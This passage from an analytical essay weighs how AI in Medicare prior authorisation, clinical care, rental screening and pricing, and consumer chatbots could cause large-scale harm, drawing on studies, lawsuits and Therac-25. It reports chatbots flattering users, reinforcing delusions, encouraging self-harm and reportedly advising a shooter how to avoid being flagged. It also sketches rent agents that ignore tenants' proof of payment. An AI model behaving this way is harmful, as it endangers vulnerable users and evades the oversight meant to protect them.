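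The best outcome data come from a study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, described in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after WISeR launched. Steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* noted that services outside the pilot showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also does not separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring permission at all.

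So far, the reported harm consists mainly of pain, delay and extra travel. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, spent 10 hours on the road to get one spinal injection, CBS News reported in *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). Hospitals in Washington State reported longer waits, according to the *Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office. Hospitals and doctors lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so their complaints need checking. By August 2026, Medicare had not released comprehensive results, according to lawmakers quoted in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

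The pilot would become more dangerous if Medicare extended it to urgent care. An early planning document listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. A two-week delay that prolongs one patient's back pain could leave another with a tumour that can no longer be treated.

### Care without a clinician

Some AI systems already make clinical decisions alone. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting them. In its main trial, it correctly identified about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. It screens patients for referral to a specialist but does not treat them, so a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary appointment.

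Utah went further in January 2026, when it let the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covered about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excluded painkillers with a high risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone.

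Reviewing 250 renewals can catch common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no dangerous errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 dangerous ones. Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans matched those of human clinicians in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. That result is encouraging, but renewals require different judgments, such as recognising that a patient's kidneys can no longer tolerate a drug she has taken safely for years.

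Not renewing a prescription also carries risk. Patients who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets, and a system that makes renewals easy could prevent strokes. A fair trial would measure those benefits as well as the errors.

### How often clinical AI is wrong, and how often it helps

In *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. The best models gave safer advice than the generalist doctors who took the same test. Newer models have appeared since, so 22 per cent is not a current error rate.

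Models that do well in tests can also do much worse when patients use them. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the British public. The models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full scenario, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, partly because people left out important details. The trial used older models.

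The evidence is better when a clinician stays in charge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers did not find a significant improvement in how patients recovered. OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study.

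MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, measured a result closer to patients' health. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI helped radiologists read the scans. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. The difference in cancers could be due to chance, but the result gives good reason to think that screening with AI was at least no worse.

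In its sample of 2019 decisions, HHS OIG found that 18 per cent of the payments insurers refused to doctors and hospitals met the rules. Most of these mistaken refusals happened because staff overlooked something or systems were badly programmed. Insurers could prevent some of them by using AI to search the file for a document that seems to be missing before they send a refusal.

Reports of physical harm are still scattered and hard to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery whose manufacturer had added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injury before the change and at least 100 afterwards, including reports of injuries to at least 10 patients. The reports are unconfirmed, and the manufacturer disputes that the AI caused injuries. Comparing the two periods would also require knowing how many operations took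 place in each.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that contained no AI, massively overdosed six cancer patients in the United States and Canada. At least three died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, remains the standard account.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than usual at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The machine moved the target away but left the beam at X-ray strength.

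The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Because the machine often stopped for trivial reasons, the operator pressed a key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose. He died about five months later.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but separate electrical circuits stopped the beam if the settings didn't match, so the fault blew fuses and injured nobody. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these circuits out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software to do the same job.

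The company also dismissed early warnings. After the first overdose, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could have delivered the beam wrongly, and the company replied that it could not. After the second, in Ontario, the company blamed a switch but never showed that it was faulty. It told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused a third patient's burns.

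The hospital's physicist and the operator found the cause only after a second patient was overdosed in Tyler, in April 1986. They practised typing the correction until they reproduced the error. The sixth overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, came from a different fault. A counter returned to zero every 256th time it increased, and the software then skipped a safety check.

Years without an accident don't make it safe to remove an independent safety limit, because the limit may be what prevented accidents. A hospital that lets an AI system set drug doses should therefore keep a fixed maximum in the pump, outside the AI's control. If many hospitals use the same AI system, a rare fault in it looks like bad luck at each one, so someone has to compare reports between hospitals.

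The analogy with the Therac-25 is weaker on scale and on how easily the fault could be found. Only 11 of the machines were in use, while one AI update could reach hundreds of hospitals. The overdoses also left burns that needed an explanation, and engineers could reproduce the fault with a fixed sequence of keys. If a language model occasionally failed to recommend a blood test, there would be no obvious injury to investigate and no fixed sequence of inputs that reproduced the error.

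### Hidden deaths and sudden ones

Denials and autonomous care have almost opposite strengths and weaknesses:

| Factor | Refusing payment | Care without a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2023 | Small in early pilots, but could grow quickly |
| Authority to act | Formally limited by a clinician's signature | Complete within the approved task |
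| Shared fault | One contractor handled half of nursing facility requests | One model or update could affect every patient it treats |
| Time to detection | Possibly years, as most patients don't appeal | Hours for a gross overdose, years for slightly worse treatment |
| Recourse | Appeals often succeed, but few patients file them | Little once the harm has happened |
| Harm per case | Cost, delay, a poorer recovery or sometimes death | From nothing to death |

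Wrongful denials could add up to a large financial loss without any single shocking event. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare an average of about $14,650 in 2022. If 68,000 patients wrongly had to pay that much, they would lose about $1 billion. At the inspector general's 13 per cent error rate, insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 requests in 2019, though many were for cheaper services. Some patients would also have gone without care, and nobody has measured how many died as a result.

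Clinical AI could also cause many deaths that are hard to notice. Suppose 200 hospitals each admit 10,000 patients a year and 2 per cent of them die. If an AI system raises the death rate to 2.02 per cent, 400 more people die across all the hospitals, but each hospital sees only 202 deaths instead of 200. Chance alone typically moves a hospital's total by about 14 in either direction. Even in the combined figures, a bad flu season could easily hide the increase.

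Now suppose a faulty update makes each of the same 200 hospitals give one patient an hour a tenfold overdose. If staff take six hours to stop it, 1,200 patients receive the wrong dose, and if 5 per cent of them die, there are 60 deaths. This would be less harmful than the hidden error, but it would cross a threshold of 50 deaths within an afternoon, and everyone would recognise it as a disaster.

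A sudden disaster is less likely for now than hidden harm, because it would require the AI to control doses directly and several checks, such as pump limits and pharmacists, to fail. Hidden harm requires only a mediocre system in wide use. In 2021, Wong and colleagues reported that a sepsis warning tool from the software company Epic, which hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted, missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic disputed their testing method.

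Goedecke's guess about healthcare therefore looks strongest for wrongful denials, because insurers make millions of decisions, have a motive to refuse and face little pressure to find mistakes. Better records would make such harm easier to catch. HHS OIG has recommended that Medicare collect data on every prior authorisation request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. Medicare could then spot a sudden jump in one contractor's refusals within months, without waiting for patients to sue.

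## Rental housing and property management

Landlords use AI to help choose tenants and set rents, and some use it to answer repair requests and chase late rent. A wrongful eviction does far more harm than a call about a $266 debt owed to a former landlord. But American landlords normally need a court order to evict anyone, and this check comes before the harm, unlike an insurance appeal.

### What landlords use AI for

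GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, examined four kinds of property software that use AI. Screening tools combine an applicant's credit, criminal, income and eviction records, and sometimes produce a score or a recommendation. Rent-setting software forecasts demand and recommends a price. The third kind advertises homes, and the fourth recognises faces at the front door. Vendors also sell AI agents that answer leasing questions, sort repair requests, chase overdue rent and prepare eviction filings, but GAO did not examine these.

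GAO gives no adoption rates for the tools it examined. North Carolina's attorney general gave a partial figure in a lawsuit, alleging that landlords used software from one company, RealPage, to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Vendors' figures describe only their customers, so they don't show how common a tool is among all landlords.

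### One bad record, many landlords

Suppose a court seals an old eviction case to hide it from future landlords, but a screening company has already copied the record. A landlord buys a report on the tenant, sees the eviction and turns her down. She then applies to five more landlords who use the same company. If all six landlords had made independent enquiries, each with a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken refusal, the chance of all six refusing her by mistake would be one in a million. If they all act on the same record, and that record has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance is 10 per cent.

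To fix the error, she has to find out that the report caused the refusals, get a copy and persuade the company to correct it. Other companies may hold their own copies. By the time she has finished, the homes she wanted will have been rented to other people.

In October 2023, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued TransUnion's rental screening business, alleging that it reported sealed and incorrect eviction records. They also alleged that it did not tell people where its information came from when they asked, which would make errors hard to correct at the source. The company settled and agreed to improve its procedures and pay compensation and a penalty.

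The Government Accountability Office reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and that about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. These figures don't give an error rate, because many applicants never see the report that led to their rejection.

A tenant-screening score can also mislead when every record behind it is accurate. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black applicants with housing vouchers, sued the screening company SafeRent Solutions after their applications were rejected because of low scores. With a voucher, a public authority pays on average more than 73 per cent of the rent directly to the landlord, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them. Cohen Milstein said that SafeRent's score did not count this income and that landlords could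 not adjust the score to include it.

SafeRent argued that it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision. Goedecke similarly argues that a person stands between most AI and the action. Fortune (2024) reported that the judge refused to dismiss the case on those grounds. The company settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval on 20 November 2024. For five years, a landlord who asks for a SafeRent score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The settlement did not determine whether the score was discriminatory.

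### One pricing model for competing landlords

RealPage's software recommends rents to competing landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it did so using private lease data that their rivals supplied daily. A landlord with ten empty apartments might normally cut the rent because the building across the street could do so first. If the recommended price already reflects what that building is privately charging, the landlord has less reason to cut.

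The software allegedly worked as its makers intended. A more accurate model would not have protected tenants and might have helped landlords charge more.

The federal case against RealPage has ended. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the judge's approval of the settlement in May 2026. The company admitted no wrongdoing, but the terms published by the Justice Department require it to:

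- stop using competitors' private data when it calculates current rents
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices
- accept a court-appointed monitor

RealPage must also keep automatic acceptance of recommended rents off unless a landlord turns it on, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. With that feature on, a recommended rent could take effect without a person reviewing it. Neither case involved an autonomous agent, though, since RealPage's software only set prices and SafeRent's only scored applicants.

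The *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina bars the property manager Greystar from using pricing tools that draw on rivals' private data, except RealPage products that comply with the federal settlement. Another large manager, Pinnacle, agreed to similar limits in September 2026.

In a separate class action, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay renters $359.9 million without admitting liability. The court gave final approval on 15 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, about $222 million will remain after legal costs, before administration costs are deducted, and the renters' claims against RealPage itself continue. Several states are also pursuing claims against RealPage and have asked the court to reject its argument that the federal settlement ends those claims, according to Law360's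 *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

The formula for dividing the class action money assumes overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. At 2 per cent, a tenant paying $1,500 a month would overpay by $360 a year, and the tenants of a million such apartments would overpay by $1 billion in less than three years.

No court has ruled that landlords overcharged. University of Pennsylvania researchers cited by GAO found that landlords who used rent-setting software raised rents and accepted more empty apartments when the economy was growing. Weaker competition could explain this, but so could better forecasts of what tenants would pay.

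### From a wrong balance to an eviction

Suppose a company manages 100,000 homes, and a change in its bank's payment references makes 5,000 paid-up tenants appear to owe a month's rent. An AI agent messages all of them. Some pay twice to avoid trouble, and most of the others send proof of payment, which the agent rejects because it checks only the company's faulty ledger.

The agent's instructions could make it harder for a tenant to object. Jean Burgess, a researcher quoted in ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), explained that a voice agent's instructions can keep it on script and steer the conversation back to commercial aims. Burgess was discussing an Australian property sales call. A rent collection agent could have similar instructions, so a tenant who says she has paid might just hear another request for payment.

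Suppose staff eventually clear 4,000 of the accounts, and the agent prepares eviction filings against the other 1,000 tenants. A judge who compared the bank statements with the ledger would probably find the mistake. Whether a judge makes that comparison depends largely on whether the tenant responds, because a court can give the landlord a default judgment if she doesn't.

von Geldern, Martin and Fyall (2024), in *Evictions by Default Judgment in Washington State*, examined 1,870 eviction cases filed in six counties in early 2024. Tenants lost 37.5 per cent of them by default, although Washington offers free lawyers to low-income tenants. A tenant who never responds never gets the lawyer. At that rate, 375 of the 1,000 tenants in the example would lose by default over rent they had paid. The true number might be lower, since people with receipts have a good reason to turn up.

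In Dallas, landlords or their representatives almost always attended eviction hearings, while tenants attended less than half the time, according to Child Poverty Action Lab's *Dallas Court Observation Project*. The Furman Center's *Half the Battle Is Just Showing Up* found that before the pandemic, tenants answered about half of the eviction cases filed in New York City.

Tenants who do attend usually have no lawyer. Pollock's *Right to Counsel* reports that, on average, 4 per cent of tenants in American eviction cases have one, compared with 83 per cent of landlords, based on local figures from different years. Pollock, who coordinates a campaign for free legal representation, notes that courts don't look for legal flaws in landlords' cases on their own initiative. In Cleveland, 14 per cent of tenants with a lawyer received an eviction order, compared with 50 per cent of those without one.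 Some of that gap may reflect differences between the tenants who found lawyers and those who didn't.

Court rules can also affect how many tenants lose by default. Clark County, Washington, stopped issuing default judgments without a hearing if one was already scheduled. Only 2 of its 374 cases then ended in a default without a hearing, compared with 135 of 370 in Snohomish County. Another 76 Clark County tenants lost because they missed their hearing, bringing the county's overall default rate to 20.9 per cent, compared with 48 per cent in Snohomish.

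Many disputes never reach a judge. *Why 96% of Eviction Cases Never Reach Court*, by the property software company Hemlane, reports that only about 2 per cent of the 8,335 eviction cases the company managed went to court. Hemlane presents this as a success for early intervention, and it may often be one. But the cases resolved without court would also include any in which a tenant paid the same rent twice or left a home she had every right to keep.

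A wrongful eviction can keep harming the tenant after they have moved. The case usually becomes a public record, which a screening company can copy and sell to the next landlord. An error in one company's ledger may then look like the tenant's history of not paying rent.

### A gas leak in the repair queue

An agent that sorts repair requests can endanger people even if it controls no money or equipment. Suppose a tenant writes late on a Sunday that the boiler is noisy and the whole family has had headaches since Friday. The headaches could be a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning, which is easy to miss because the gas has no smell and the early symptoms resemble flu. If the agent classifies the message as a noisy boiler and books an engineer for Thursday, and no employee reads it before then, the family may keep using the heating and breathing the gas.

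An AI agent that sorts repair requests could have high overall accuracy and still miss emergencies. If a company receives 400,000 requests a year and 50 of them describe a gas or carbon monoxide emergency, the agent could miss all 50 and still classify more than 99.98 per cent of requests correctly. The company would have to test the agent specifically on emergencies, including ones where the tenant doesn't mention gas.

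Human staff also miss such warnings, particularly at night. An agent could ask every tenant with a heating fault whether anyone feels ill, even at 3 a.m. when the office is closed. This might save lives if a worrying answer immediately reaches a person or an emergency service.

Even a poor agent would probably not cause a disaster with more than 50 deaths. If it missed 5 of the 50 emergencies and two people died in each home, ten people would die over the year, probably in different buildings. Killing more than 50 people in a single event would take something like a gas explosion in a large apartment block. Carbon monoxide alarms also protect tenants even if the agent fails, as electrical circuits protected patients from the Therac-20's faulty software.

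### How large the harm could become

The same landlord can use AI in ways that carry very different risks:

| Factor | Screening | Arrears and eviction | Gas and carbon monoxide reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | One supplier can serve many landlords | About 3.6 million eviction filings a year in the United States | Few true emergencies per landlord |
| Authority to act | High if landlords follow the score | Can send demands, but eviction normally needs a court | High if no person reads requests marked as routine |
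| Shared fault | One record or scoring rule affects many applications | One ledger fault can affect thousands of tenants | One model may miss the same warning signs everywhere |
| Time to detection | Possibly years | Weeks, if staff act on objections | Hours, or after someone is hurt |
| Recourse | Often too late for the home in question | Good for tenants who respond, poor for those who default | An alarm or emergency line, if the tenant recognises the danger |
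| Harm per case | A lost home or a longer search | A lost home and a damaging record | Up to the death of a household |

In rental housing, AI is much more likely to cause harm that accumulates than a single large event. Rent-setting is the clearest route to losses above $1 billion, because a small overcharge on many apartments would be enough, even if nobody loses a home. These losses could also occur without an AI agent.

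A mass wrongful eviction is possible but would take a bigger fault than in the example. At the same rates, 5,000 wrongful default judgments would require a fault affecting about 1.3 million homes. The fault would therefore probably have to begin with a software supplier that serves many landlords, and staff would have to ignore thousands of complaints for weeks. Goedecke's guess is weaker for landlords than for government benefit recovery, where the agency can often take the money first.

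There is very little evidence about AI agents. GAO did not review the ones that chase rent arrears or handle repairs, and the Washington researchers did not record whether software had prepared the eviction filings. The arrears and gas examples illustrate how harm could happen and are not evidence that it has happened.

Eviction filings leave a public record. Hartley (2026), in *Preliminary Analysis*, counted 1.23 million filings in 2025 in places where about a third of American renters live. In the Atlanta area, 100 buildings accounted for 22,711 of them. A court that tracked filings by landlord could notice a sudden jump and ask for the landlord's ledgers before issuing any default judgments.

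## Chatbots and people in crisis

More than a billion people use chatbots, usually in private, and some of them are suicidal, psychotic or planning violence. A chatbot only produces text, and the user decides what to do with it, but a harmful answer to one of these users could contribute to a death, which no appeal can reverse. There is often no clerk, doctor or judge to notice the answer.

A chatbot's users all share one model, so a bad change to it can reach vulnerable people everywhere at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Goedecke thought the update could plausibly have contributed to violence, though he knew of no specific case.

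### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society applied that share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

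If the share stayed the same, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million such people. We can't multiply the weekly number by 52 to get a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in more than one week.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

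The company warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low figures. If its software wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of users as suicidal, that would be 400,000 people a week, a third of the total. The software could also miss people who hide their intentions. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis.

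### Agreement, long conversations and dependence

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot answers that his suspicions make sense. He returns every night with new evidence, until the conversation contains hundreds of messages that treat the spying as fact. After a month he trusts the chatbot more than he trusts his sister, who keeps telling him to see a doctor. Clinicians and plaintiffs' lawyers describe a similar progression in real cases.

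There is good experimental evidence that chatbots agree too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also preferred the flattering model, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep it flattering. But the experiments involved ordinary quarrels, and a person with psychosis may react differently.

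Much of the evidence on long conversations comes from OpenAI itself. In August 2025, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. By October, it reported over 95 per cent reliability on a new test of difficult long conversations, which it had designed itself. Checking messages one at a time can also miss a danger that builds up slowly, as OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*.

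The evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

OpenAI's models have improved on its own safety tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired answer 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers, so the standard is uncertain. In February 2026 the company removed GPT-4o, an older model that critics considered too agreeable, from its consumer app, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful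 Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

### Counting harmful answers

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method for separating harm from exposure mainly on cases in which American users sought support from a chatbot and its answers encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

The researchers matched two entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both about individual suicides. Of the twelve entries they matched for 2025, six described individual cases, three described safety tests and three were composites covering many users or chatbots. Two of the composites, one based on OpenAI's figures and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters, accounted for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 cases counted for that year. By contrast, the OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the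 researchers removed duplicates and composite entries.

They therefore built a separate estimate. They applied OpenAI's 0.15 per cent to the estimated number of American chatbot users each week, then applied the share of bad answers in OpenAI's tests:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |
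| Share with a harmful answer | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the risk per conversation fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. In their simulation, that classification had a probability of 58.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating".

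The researchers assumed that 60 per cent of answers were bad until July 2025 and only 8 per cent by the end of that year. On their figures, the 34 million weekly users of January 2024 would have had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week, and the 243 million weekly users of December 2025 about 29,000. The yearly total still rose because use grew quickly in the first half of 2025, before the safeguards improved.

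The estimate of 4 million is probably too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. An answer could also fail OpenAI's test without encouraging anyone to do anything. The estimate also assumes other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, although some companion chatbots are popular with teenagers and built to agree with them. It counts bad answers, most of which presumably did not lead to an injury.

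### The lawsuits over suicides

In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denies the allegation and argues that his misuse of ChatGPT contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including suicides.

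In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the suits against OpenAI into one proceeding (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Not all of them involve a death. The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

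Nine states have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. That allegation may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state could show that OpenAI misled parents without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

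### Attackers who used chatbots

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them children, and then killed herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the shooting say that two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it considered the threat neither imminent nor credible enough. She then opened a second account.

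Mother Jones' *OpenAI can no longer keep a school shooter's disturbing ChatGPT logs secret* (2026) reported that the Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that it produced violent fantasies and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT drove her to attack. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but outsiders should soon be able to check its reporting. On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as tactical advice on weapons (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)).

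Goedecke thought a mass shooting encouraged by AI could be the first AI disaster, but he doubted that language models could persuade anybody to commit one. The Tumbler Ridge shooting doesn't prove him wrong, because the attacker might have acted even without a chatbot. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by her, according to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026). A threat-assessment specialist told the magazine that single cases don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives.

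But a chatbot can contribute to an attack without persuading anyone. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, said that chatbots let vulnerable people put together a plan in minutes that they could not have made themselves. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Minutes before the shooting, the man accused of it asked ChatGPT a practical question about his weapon and got an answer. If the answer made the attack deadlier, ChatGPT helped cause some of the harm, even if the gunman had already decided to attack. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

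Two other cases come closer to persuasion. In Greenwich, Connecticut, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune (2025)). In April 2026, a federal judge let one suit over the deaths proceed without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused them. In Florida, a family alleges that Google's Gemini drew a man into delusional missions, including one in which he was armed and came close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. Google said that its safeguards generally work well but that AI models aren't perfect. If the family is right, Goedecke was too confident about persuasion.

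The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also rely on OpenAI's failure to warn the police. If a warning would have prevented the shooting, that failure was a cause, whatever ChatGPT said to the shooter. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and that the US Constitution's free-speech protections cover conversations with chatbots. In November it asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits.

Reporting every flagged user could send the police far more false reports than real ones. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users. The police would receive about 10,000 false reports, or 111 for every attacker caught. Human reviewers could remove many of these, but human reviewers had already looked at Van Rootselaar's account.

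Attribution has therefore been less of an obstacle than Goedecke expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's government sued the company. The number of deaths is a bigger obstacle, because the toll at Tumbler Ridge was far below a threshold of 50 and very few lone attackers have killed that many people.

### What would have happened without the chatbot

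Many chatbot users who died by suicide might have done so anyway. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, 800 million users would include about 72,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. Journalists and lawyers could find thousands of people who had discussed their distress with a chatbot before they died, but they could not tell from the chat logs alone which of them would otherwise have lived.

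That argument doesn't rule out chatbots as a cause in every case. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental health problems before months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). They also say he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them. Even someone who was already ill might have survived if the chatbot had directed them to get help.

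Chatbots may also prevent deaths. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed by Dartmouth College researchers, participants with depression improved much more over four weeks than those on a waiting list. Staff monitored its conversations, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. But many people use general chatbots for similar support. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 35 per cent of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for their mental health.

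If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate among 800 million users by 1 per cent, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year. Either change would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics. Chatbots could therefore plausibly cause more than 50 deaths in total, though they are much less likely to cause that many in a single event. It isn't clear whether their overall effect is harmful.

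People in distress may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so comparing users with non-users would not show whether chatbots affect suicide risk. A better study would randomly give users one of two chatbot versions that both meet a minimum safety standard, then compare suicide attempts and deaths. Detecting a 10 per cent difference in deaths would take about 18 million people in each group for a year. OpenAI has enough users for that, but it would need their consent and access to health records. Suicide attempts are much more common than deaths, so a study of attempts could be far smaller.

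## Software, networks and financial markets

Automated systems can crash millions of computers, or buy billions of dollars' worth of shares, before anyone notices an error. A bank or an exchange may have only minutes to correct a mistake, whereas a landlord usually has weeks to withdraw a wrong eviction notice. A fault at one bank can also delay payments at others. Many of these organisations use the same operating systems, security programs and cloud services, so a fault in one of those products can affect thousands of them at once.

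The two failures that show this most clearly, at Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024, did not involve AI.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its software placed millions of orders that nobody wanted. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, published its findings in 2013. They trace the failure back nine years:

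1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
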